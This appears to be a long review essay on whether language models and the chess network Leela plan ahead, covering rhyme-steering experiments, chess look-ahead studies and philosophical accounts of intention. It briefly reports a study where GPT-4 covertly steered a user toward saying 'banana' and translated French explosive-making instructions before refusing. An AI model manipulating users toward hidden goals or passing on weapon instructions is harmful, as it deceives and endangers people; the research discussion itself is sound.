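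The test of backward planning is therefore more important, and the teams ran it quite differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could favour the rhyme, and they compared the result with chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word. Because this strong cue was present in both conditions, a modest contribution from the words in between could easily have gone unnoticed. They also acknowledge that their features captured only some of the rhyme information, which may have weakened the steering. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and their prompts already supplied the opening words of the second line.

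The results also depend on which models were tested. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B as well as Gemma3 27B, and neither of the other teams tested Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui's result is therefore compatible with a newline planning site in other models. Size alone can't explain where a planning site forms, since Gemma2 9B has one at the newline and Llama-3.1-70B apparently doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3, whose larger models, in all of Ma and Rui's tests, relied on information at the first line's last word to rhyme.

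Gemma3 27B is probably the best example of lookahead planning in verse in an open model. Two teams changed its rhymes by steering the model at the newline, and its second lines then led up to the new rhyme about as well as they did after steering at the last word. But the target is mostly a sound, and the evidence that the model writes toward it comes from one team's regeneration test. In Qwen-3's couplets, the rhyme information certainly affects the last word, but there is little sign that the model writes the rest of the line to suit it.

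### Later tests and larger models

Jacopin published the newest of these tests in September 2026. He found no plan at the newline in his small models, but injecting the word "around" there made Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still keeps the original rhyme.

This exposed a problem with checking only a line's last word, since a line that both begins and ends with "around" counts as a success. On that measure, steering raised the number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720. When Jacopin excluded lines containing the injected word anywhere, the count under steering fell to zero. He made this recount after seeing the results, but the same problem could affect any experiment that injects a word and then looks for it at the end of the line.

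He also replaced the newline's whole state in Gemma 2 2B, without a transcoder. With the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines had the other rhyme, compared with 4 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The swapped states did differ, so the newline carried some record of the previous line's last word, but that record had no detectable effect on the rhyme. His earlier *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) had presented similar steering results as a replication of the Haiku finding, but the steering there worked at the last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme word.

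Jacopin criticises Maar and colleagues for using the same multiplier in every model, since the length of the steering vector varies about tenfold between the models he checked. This matters less than it might seem, because the vector's length reflects how far apart the rhyme families are in each model. A more serious problem is that, in his tests, their method lowered the rate of rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30% but raised it in Gemma 2 2B, even when he matched the size of the intervention. The same kind of intervention evidently has different effects in different models, which is a reason for caution about calling the mechanism universal.

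There is much less evidence for larger models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method that converts a model's activations into ordinary sentences. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completes a couplet, the method produces text describing a plan to end on "rabbit". By itself, this result is closer to a probe than to an intervention. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that Anthropic's researchers changed the model's output in some examples by editing the decoded text, but that this text can contain false claims.

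The carrot couplet, whose published ending is "rabbit", had been public for almost a year when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If the researchers reused it, the model may have remembered the ending rather than planned it. Using a new couplet would avoid this problem, and a regeneration test on the result would show whether the line leads up to its last word. None of the open-model studies tests backward planning in models with more than 32 billion parameters.

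## Look-ahead in a chess-playing network

Some chess positions have only one winning line, so researchers know in advance which future moves to look for in a network. It is harder to know which word a language model ought to be planning when it writes a couplet, because a couplet can end in many acceptable ways. Most of the chess research studies Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program. Researchers found that Leela's network represents a move it will make two turns later and uses that representation to choose its current move. They also found thousands of positions in which the network represents a winning line and then plays something else, so it isn't always aiming for a future it represents.

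### How Leela chooses a move

In competition, Leela uses a tree search to explore possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those replies and so on. A neural network guides the search by suggesting which moves to explore and estimating who is winning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. Given one position, the network computes a probability for every legal move in a single run, so any look-ahead has to happen inside its 15 layers.

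The network is a strong player even without the search. On the chess site Lichess, a bot using only a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree searches in a single run. It could have done this by learning to look ahead, or by learning which moves searches tend to select in certain kinds of position.

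The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, and attention carries information between squares in both directions. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design that added over 100 rating points to Leela's strength, and reports that using squares as tokens makes a network's activity easier to interpret.

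A heuristic selects a move from features of the current position, for example by favouring knight moves that attack two pieces. Look-ahead means representing particular future moves and using them to choose the current one, so it is a form of lookahead planning. Search also compares different lines of play. In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner imagines a network that examines one promising line and falls back on a safe-looking move if the line turns out badly. Such a network would use look-ahead but arguably not search.

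### A checkmate two turns away

Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). In the main example that Jenner and colleagues use, Black's king is in the corner, on h8, and White has one winning line:

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check.
2. Black captures the knight with the pawn from h7, which is the only reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4. The pawn has left the h column, so the rook attacks the king along it, and this is checkmate.

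After Black's capture, White has lost a knight and seems to have gained nothing. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows it. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the checkmate is the target and the knight move is a step toward it.

Jenner and colleagues made a small change to this position at h6 that spoiled the knight move. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, replacing the activations on h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers the most important square was g6, where the network's output has to register the knight move. In the middle layers it was h4, although the rook won't get there until White's next turn.

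### Interfering with the follow-up move

A network could play many positions well by heuristics alone, so Jenner and colleagues looked for puzzles where that was unlikely. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each move the player had to find a probability of at least 50%, a much smaller network gave each of those moves at most 10%, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. The smaller network had 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. About 22,500 puzzles remained (2.5% of the original set).

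Similarly, each change to a position, such as adding a pawn, had to make Leela stop choosing the winning move while barely affecting the tiny network's evaluation of it. A shallow heuristic would mostly fail to detect the importance of such a change.

The researchers measured the damage in log odds. If the network gives the winning move probability *p*, its log odds are:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Replacing the activations on the landing square of the follow-up (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Each puzzle has 61 squares besides the two landing squares and the changed square. Replacing the activations on the most damaging of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

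One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the link between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to about 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

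They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose best line continues past the follow-up, and stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the follow-up's landing square. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, made little difference.

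Finally, they trained a probe to identify the follow-up's landing square. Given the first move's landing square *a*, the probe scores each square *y* by multiplying the activations *h* on the two squares by learned matrices *U* and *V* and comparing the results:

score(*y*) = *Uh*(*y*) · *Vh*(*a*)

The probe's highest-scoring square was correct 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was correct only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. Accuracy was this high partly because the researchers had kept only puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is predictable.

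The interventions are the stronger evidence, but they show less than the rabbit experiment in one respect. When Lindsey and colleagues put a new target into Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a line toward it. Jenner told Daniel Filan, in the podcast episode *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that his team had no comparable result in which adding a future move made Leela choose a different first move. Subtracting the direction their probe had found often harmed Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size. Their main experiments show that Leela's play depends on information about the follow-up, but they don't show that substituting a different follow-up would change the first move to match.

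Some of the selected puzzles showed no effect at all, and Jenner says the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, but in only 47% of the original set. These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, especially sacrifices, but they provide little evidence about how it plays the rest of a game.

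Leela's planning also differs from Haiku's in what happens after the first step. Haiku's plan reaches the end of the line through attention, but none of Leela's activations survive from one turn to the next. Once Black has taken the knight, the network runs on the new position and has to find the rook move again. The earlier representation of the rook move clearly shaped the knight move, as in backward planning, but it influences the later rook move only through the board, by helping to get the knight to g6.

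### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on longer lines and found traces of information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' turns (the seventh move is the player's own fourth). The evidence weakens with distance. Interfering with the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle, but the effect for the seventh was small. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

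The results depended heavily on the position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player followed up elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head made much difference. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't. Leela doesn't seem to use one planning procedure everywhere. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that the Qwen-3 models plan for some tasks and not for others. But L12H12 responded to similar patterns of squares whether they occurred at the start of a line or several moves into it, so the mechanism is somewhat general.

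Cruz also tested whether Leela represents more than one line of play. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles were suitable, with two plausible first moves that each had a clear continuation and its own landing squares. Interfering with the follow-up in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This is close to what one would expect from a player who notices that a plan has stopped working and turns to the alternative.

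However, a simpler explanation is that the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 100%, so making one line less attractive tends to raise the probability of the other. The experiment shows that each line's follow-up supports its own first move, but not that any step in the network compares the two lines.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that bears more directly on whether Leela compares alternatives. In a few puzzles with two routes to checkmate, his team interfered with one route at a time, and Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than they would expect from the separate effects. The network seemed to represent that either route would be enough. The team never ran a systematic experiment, so this is only weak evidence of search.

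### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that Leela might simply recognise patterns that extend over several moves. In the case of the knight sacrifice, the network could learn that knight to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h column. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Applying this pattern would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so interfering with h4 would damage the network's play even if it never worked through the line.

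On this view, the real difference is how the network would handle something new. A network that looks ahead could combine familiar moves into a checkmate it has never seen, because it can follow the line and assess the result, whereas one that recognises patterns would need to have seen that kind of checkmate, with its exceptions, during training.

Jenner replied that networks fall on a spectrum, from memorising this one arrangement of pieces to applying the same idea more generally, such as to the other side of the board, to any checkmate by a rook, or to trapping a queen instead of a king. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed out that the attention heads his team found do similar work in a wide range of positions. The commenter was not persuaded, because using even a very broad pattern is still pattern recognition. For human players, recognising a combination at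 a glance feels quite different from calculating it.

The critic later tested the idea using Leela's estimate of its winning chances. If Leela finds the first move of a forced checkmate by looking ahead to the checkmate, that estimate should also be high. The critic gave Leela 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move, and it chose the right move in just over half of them. Yet its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% in the forced checkmates it solved, against about 30% in those it missed. It also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player calculating move by move.

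Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that Leela probably gets many first moves right by luck, because the winning move happens to look natural. He had tried to prevent this in his own selection by discarding puzzles that the tiny network could solve. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic's test shows that a correct first move is poor evidence that Leela has calculated the rest of the line. But the test involved no intervention and used different puzzles, so it does not overturn the results about the follow-up square.

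A more recent experiment gives the critic some support. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. A newer Leela network gave this move a probability of only 29%. When the researchers removed a white pawn on the other side of the board, irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%. They attribute the low figure to features that overrate White's need to defend. A player who had looked one move ahead would be sure of the checkmate with that pawn still on the board.

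The dispute matters because, if activity on h4 means only that the rook can get there, it describes the current board and not a later state. The piece-movement heads are the best reason to think it means more. Blocking only the rook heads prevents the network from using what a rook would do from a square where no rook yet stands. A pattern could include that information too, but a network that computes it with the same heads in position after position is already doing something close to looking ahead. Cruz accepts that the results don't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and seems right about that general question. But there is good evidence for the narrower claim that Leela's representation of a follow-up move helps it choose its first move.

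### The opponent's replies

A chess player who looks ahead has to represent moves she doesn't want. Before sacrificing the knight, she needs to check whether Black can guard h4 or block the column. If she foresees a strong defence, she represents it as clearly as her own checkmate, but she isn't aiming at it. So even if we had a perfect record of the future moves a player has in mind, we couldn't tell from that alone which of them she intends.

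Leela's network appears to contain information about the opponent's moves as well as its own. Cruz trained probes that identified where both players' future moves would land, with high accuracy in the later layers. Jenner also mentions an attention head, not included in the paper, that seemed to follow the opponent's likely moves. But both Cruz and Jenner's team interfered with the landing squares of the opponent's replies and found little direct effect. The evidence that Leela uses its representation of these replies is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it uses its representation of its own follow-up.

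Jenner and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. If the network no longer represents Black's capture of the knight, moving the knight to g6 should look at least as good as before, but if it no longer represents the rook's checkmate, there is no longer a reason to move the knight there. Representations of the reply and the follow-up would then have opposite effects on the decision, which could distinguish a threat from a target even though both are future moves.

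Lin and colleagues found a feature that does count against a move in this way. In their position, it marks the squares that Black's rook defends along its row. The rook doesn't defend the pawn that White's queen can capture. When the researchers copied the feature's activity onto that pawn's square, as though the rook defended it, the probability of the queen's capture fell from 29% to 9%. The feature describes what the rook covers now, so it doesn't quite represent a future reply. But it shows how information about what the opponent could do influences Leela's choice without being an outcome the choice is meant to bring about.

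### Winning lines that Leela rejects

The evidence is stronger for lines that the network represents but doesn't follow. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They fed its activations after each layer through the part that normally produces the final move probabilities, to see which move would rank first if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer, but the final output ranked another move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles.

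They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. In each one, the network would find the rest of the winning line if the first move were played for it. The correct move usually began with a check or a capture, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In about two-thirds of them, the network chose a quiet move instead.

To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments. They got similar results, though with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the correct follow-up was again unusually important. A probe could identify the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one forced checkmate, the network gave the winning first move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the single link in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%, so the represented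 follow-up was still raising the probability of a move the network wasn't going to play.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the winning line in the last layers. When they steered the network to weigh the opponent's threats less heavily, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in their general test set that it hadn't solved at any layer. The steering may therefore work partly by favoring bold moves in puzzles where such moves are usually right, and not only by undoing an override. This casts some doubt on the proposed cause, but not on the finding that Leela can represent a winning line, give it some weight and play another move.

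Cruz had similarly noticed, on a smaller scale, that L12H12 tended to carry information along the objectively best line even in puzzles where Leela ranked a different move first. Lin and colleagues compared the features behind the network's top two moves in each position and found that only about 7% were shared. The network evidently does separate work on a move it doesn't choose. But this work is on candidates for the current move and doesn't necessarily include a future line for each.

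Someone who thinks that steering toward a represented target is enough for intention can accept all of this. In the forgotten puzzles, the network doesn't steer toward the checkmate, because it never plays the first move toward it. The checkmate is more like something a person wants but gives up for a safer option. The forgotten puzzles do show that one can't conclude the network is aiming at a future move just because it represents that move and the representation has some influence on its decision. The influence has to be strong enough to determine what the network does.

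The experiments don't show what role the checkmate plays in Leela's choice of the winning move. Jenner distinguishes two possibilities in his interview with Filan. The network might start from a desirable checkmate and work back to a move that prepares it, in which case the checkmate is an end for which the network finds a means. Or it might work out what would probably follow each possible first move and use that to judge the move, in which case the checkmate is part of a prediction that happens to favour one move. His team's results fit both. In the discussion of his post, he adds that they wouldn't show whether Leela is really "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning.

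## Whether the represented future is an aim or only a forecast

Jenner suggests that the network may work back from the checkmate as an aim, or may use it only as part of a prediction. Both possibilities apply to the rhymes. When a model represents "rabbit" before writing the line, "rabbit" could be an aim that the model writes toward or a forecast of how the line will end.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Anscombe contrasts mistakes in judgment with mistakes in performance, and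 philosophers usually explain this contrast as a difference in direction of fit (Frost 2012). A forecast should match the world, whereas an aim should be met by changing the world.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A language model learns from text that people have already written. If it predicts "rabbit" and the text continues with "habit", the training procedure adjusts the model to match the text, which is the detective's direction of fit. When the model writes, however, there is no finished text to match. If it gives "like" a probability of 0.32, that is both an estimate of how the text will continue and the chance that the model will write "like" next.

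Anscombe thought an intuitive sense of the difference between predicting and intending couldn't explain it, so she looked at how people justify what they say about the future. Someone who predicts rain can offer evidence, and someone who announces a walk can offer a reason for walking. But this test doesn't separate prediction from intention in a couplet, where the same rhyme can serve as both evidence and reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "rabbit" through its rhyme with "grab it", which is a reason to end the line with "rabbit" and also good evidence that whoever is writing the couplet will do so.

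One possible test is whether the target or the text changes when they conflict. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb in a counting problem, the larger Qwen-3 models tended to change the number to fit it, as the detective would. But a model that writes one token at a time can't go back and correct the verb. A shopper who can't take anything out of his basket might also have to change his list, so this result may not show that the target was only a forecast.

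*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests that the forecast might be about the person writing the text. People write to achieve their own goals, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what the author believes and wants. In a toy experiment, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents by three types of imaginary author with different beliefs. By the fifth statement in a document, a probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of the documents it wrote contained that type's statements. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but its representation of an author controlled what it wrote.

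On this view, the "rabbit" feature could be part of a forecast of what a likely poet is aiming at. Andreas also points out that a language model doesn't start out committed to any particular author. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it then has to continue as someone who believes this would.

He proposes a general way to tell beliefs from desires inside a system. A belief carries a lot of information about what the system has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the system does. By this standard "rabbit" is at least partly a belief, because it depends on the line the model has just read. But many intentions also depend on observations. An intention to take an umbrella because it is raining, for example, carries information about the weather. The standard may work for basic desires, but it doesn't settle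 how to classify an intermediate target such as "rabbit".

### The sum over possible endings

The strongest case for the forecasting view comes from elementary probability. Suppose *w* stands for the word that will end the line. Then

*p*(next word | context) = Σ *p*(*w* | context) × *p*(next word | context, *w*)

where the sum runs over every possible end word. To estimate whether "like" comes next, one takes each possible ending, asks how likely "like" would be if the line ended that way, and weights the answer by how likely that ending is.

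For illustration, suppose that only two endings are possible, "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. Suppose also that "like" has a probability of 0.5 if the line will end in "rabbit" and 0.05 if it will end in "habit". (These numbers are invented.) Then the probability of "like" is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

If we remove "rabbit", "habit" becomes certain and the probability of "like" falls to 0.05. Something similar happened in Haiku, where suppressing "rabbit" changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. Backward planning then looks like ordinary inference about how the line will end. The calculation contains a list of endings and their probabilities, and nothing in it marks any ending as wanted.

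The same formula applies to the shorter cases. "Accountant" raises the probability of "an" because "an" is much more likely before that noun than before most others, whereas "Austin" has no effect on the probability of "is". So Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning holds only where the probability of the next word depends on the later word.

It also explains how a forecast can make its own outcome more likely. Once the model has written "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.6 to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. If it writes something else, the probability falls to 0.30 / 0.68, or about 0.44. Each word is evidence about the ending at every later step, so the line can end in "rabbit" without the model aiming for it.

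However, the formula holds for anything that assigns probabilities to whole lines, including a system that never represents an ending. It also holds for human poets. If we watched a poet write the second line, we could calculate our expectations about her next word in the same way, even if she had already settled on "rabbit" before she started the line.

### Planning as inference

A system with an explicit goal can choose its actions by the same kind of calculation used to make a forecast. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes an agent with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and rewards. The agent could plan by following possible actions forward and comparing the results. It could also assume that it will be rewarded and infer which actions would make that assumption most plausible.

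In the illustrated version, information passes through the model in both directions. Messages from the present give the probability of reaching each later state. Messages from the reward give the likelihood that the agent passed through each state, assuming the reward arrives. The agent combines the two, adjusts its plan and repeats the process until it finds the best plan. Roboticists have used such methods to work out how a robot can grasp a partly hidden object. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* uses the same idea in a model of the brain.

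Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the mathematics. He adds a variable *O* to each step, which equals 1 if the step is optimal, and links it to the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s*:

*p*(*O* = 1 | *s*, *a*) = exp(*r*(*s*, *a*))

Rewards must be zero or negative here for the result to be a valid probability. If the agent knows exactly what each action will do, assuming *O* = 1 at every step makes the probability of a whole plan proportional to exp(total reward). A plan with a total reward of −1 is therefore about 7.4 times as probable as one with −3. The agent "infers" what it will do, but it also acts to achieve a goal its designers gave it. So being able to write Haiku's planning as inference doesn't show that Haiku has no aim.

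This reply shows that the sum over endings doesn't settle whether the model has an aim, but it gives no reason to think that it has one. Levine points out that the model without *O* can't solve control problems, because it has no notion of reward. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* draws a related distinction between inference in perception, which starts from past observations, and inference about what to do, which starts from desired future outcomes. The sum over endings resembles inference in perception, since it starts only from the text so far.

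The prompt "A rhyming couplet:" makes the model continue the text on the assumption that the result will rhyme. This doesn't show that the prompt serves as *O*, because a pure forecaster would use the prompt too, as evidence about what kind of text this is.

We can't determine from the mathematics which description is right. Levine notes that we can count any built-in tendency to choose some actions over others as part of the reward instead. For example, we could say that the model expects "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4, or that it has no prior expectation but gets a reward of ln 0.6 (about −0.51) for "rabbit" and ln 0.4 (about −0.92) for "habit". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. We could also describe a biased coin as pursuing heads in this way.

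Some neuroscientists reject a sharp distinction between aims and forecasts even in people. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* proposes replacing the question of how we decide what to do with the question of how we infer what we will do. *Hierarchical Active Inference* sets out a theory in which a goal is simply an outcome with a high prior probability, and the brain does not represent its value separately. If that is right, one state can be both an aim and a forecast, so Haiku's targets could be aims even though they are also forecasts. But this argument rests on a contested theory. Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledged in 2012 that most work on planning as inference was theoretical and that researchers still had to find predictions that would distinguish it from rival accounts.

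Inference and sensible planning give different answers when the outcome depends partly on luck. If I assume that I will be rich tomorrow and infer what I probably did tonight, buying a lottery ticket looks like an excellent choice, because the assumption also makes it likely that I picked the winning numbers. Levine shows that the simple version of planning as inference has this fault. It favours very risky actions because it treats the world's behaviour as something the agent can influence. He corrects this by holding the world's probabilities fixed and letting only the agent's choices change.

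A couplet is a poor place to tell an aim from a forecast, because the model itself writes every word between the newline and the rhyme. Chess offers a better chance, since the opponent also moves. A network that chose its move by assuming it would win might sacrifice a knight even if the sacrifice worked only when the opponent blundered. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so their results provide little evidence on this question.

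### Computing something for later use

Asking what a computation is for might reveal an aim. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activity at one token might help it later. (This is Lionel Levine; Sergey Levine wrote the tutorial.) In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the model computes whatever is most useful for the next token, and this also happens to help later.

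To separate them, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Normally, training also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors in predicting later ones. They blocked this, so that training adjusted the computation at each token only to improve the prediction made there. They call the result a myopic model. If ordinary training produces a much better model than myopic training, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

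They first tested this on an artificial task. At each step the model received a random number. Usually it only had to repeat that number, but with probability *p* it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. Computing the sine of a number as it arrives has no immediate use but saves work later. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, even when *p* was only 0.01 and more than 90% of the computed values would never be needed. With *p* at 0.3, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models. A model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

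On real text, the difference was much smaller. A small GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model this small does. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

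The "accountant" feature could easily be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model choose "an" immediately. The "rabbit" feature at the newline looks more like pre-caching, because the next word is "His", and knowing that the line will end in "rabbit" probably doesn't help much in predicting it. Nobody has tested this by training a myopic version of Haiku.

But pre-caching wouldn't show that "rabbit" is an aim. The networks in the artificial task stored sines for later use without trying to bring those sines about. Text prediction doesn't reward a model for steering either, because the training text is already fixed and writing "like" can't make "rabbit" more likely to follow. Developers usually train chat models further by scoring answers the models have written themselves. In that training, a good score for a whole couplet does reinforce early words for making its ending possible. If a planned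 rhyme's strength comes from that training, it is easier to think of the rhyme as an aim.

### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of intent based on behaviour. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow. More generally, an agent intends an outcome *o* of its action *a* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent were *a′* also guaranteed to produce *o*.

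The test separates aims from foreseen side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Since it is hard to know what an AI system values, Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on whether the system changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it responded to a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept trying to get them to say "banana". By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

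The test can wrongly attribute intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Telling a system that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it other information, and the system may be responding to that.

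To apply the test to the couplet, we would tell the model that an editor will end the line with "rabbit" whatever the model writes. If the model had written "like" only to make "rabbit" appear, it would no longer need to. On the forecasting view, "like" should become more likely because "rabbit" is now certain. In the illustrative example, the probability of "like" rises from 0.32 to 0.5.

A human poet would probably keep "like" as well, so this test is less clean than it looks. The model could write "rabbit" at any point, and the earlier words are needed only to make it fit. A poet who wants a good couplet still has to make the line lead up to the editor's word. A better experiment would guarantee the good couplet, for example by telling the model that a finished line will replace whatever it writes, and then check whether the model still prepares a rhyme. None of the rhyme studies did this.

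The knight sacrifice suits the test better because White clearly loses something by it. If White were going to deliver checkmate anyway, there would be no reason to give up the knight. Researchers could approximate this case by changing the position so that White has a checkmate that doesn't need the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues instead changed positions so that the winning move no longer worked. That is closer to testing Anscombe's condition that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't. Leela stopped choosing the move, but the researchers had kept only changes that had this effect.

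Even if Leela abandoned the sacrifice once it had an easier checkmate, we couldn't be sure that it had an aim of its own. It might only be copying the choices of the tree searches it learned to imitate, which would abandon the sacrifice too. Similarly, a language model that accurately predicts what a poet would write should change its line whenever the poet would. A perfect forecaster of a goal-directed system will pass every behavioural test that the system passes, provided that the forecaster does what it predicts the system would do.

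Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition of intention could apply to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A car's route planner easily meets the definition because it stops giving directions once the car has arrived. The definition is therefore good for identifying which outcome explains a system's steps. Anyone who maintains that such a system is only forecasting would have to base that claim on something other than its behaviour, such as how it was trained or what its internal states do.

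## The case that steering toward a target already is intention

A defender of the minimal account can accept that "rabbit" is a forecast as well as a target. In her view, we attribute an intention to something when doing so explains what it does, and a target that controls a line of verse explains a good deal of what the model writes. The best-known example of this way of thinking is the chess computer in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971).

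### The intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves by reading the program and working through the instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. Tracing the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) would also work in principle but take far too long. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player does better to take the intentional stance, which means working out which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expecting that move.

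Dennett thinks it is a small step from there to calling the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. He doesn't claim that it really has them, and he thinks doubts on that point are misplaced, because we would predict the same moves whatever we called these states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. The stance lets us treat Leela as if it intended checkmate even if it intends nothing, so it doesn't by itself establish premise 5, that steering toward a represented target is sufficient for intending it.

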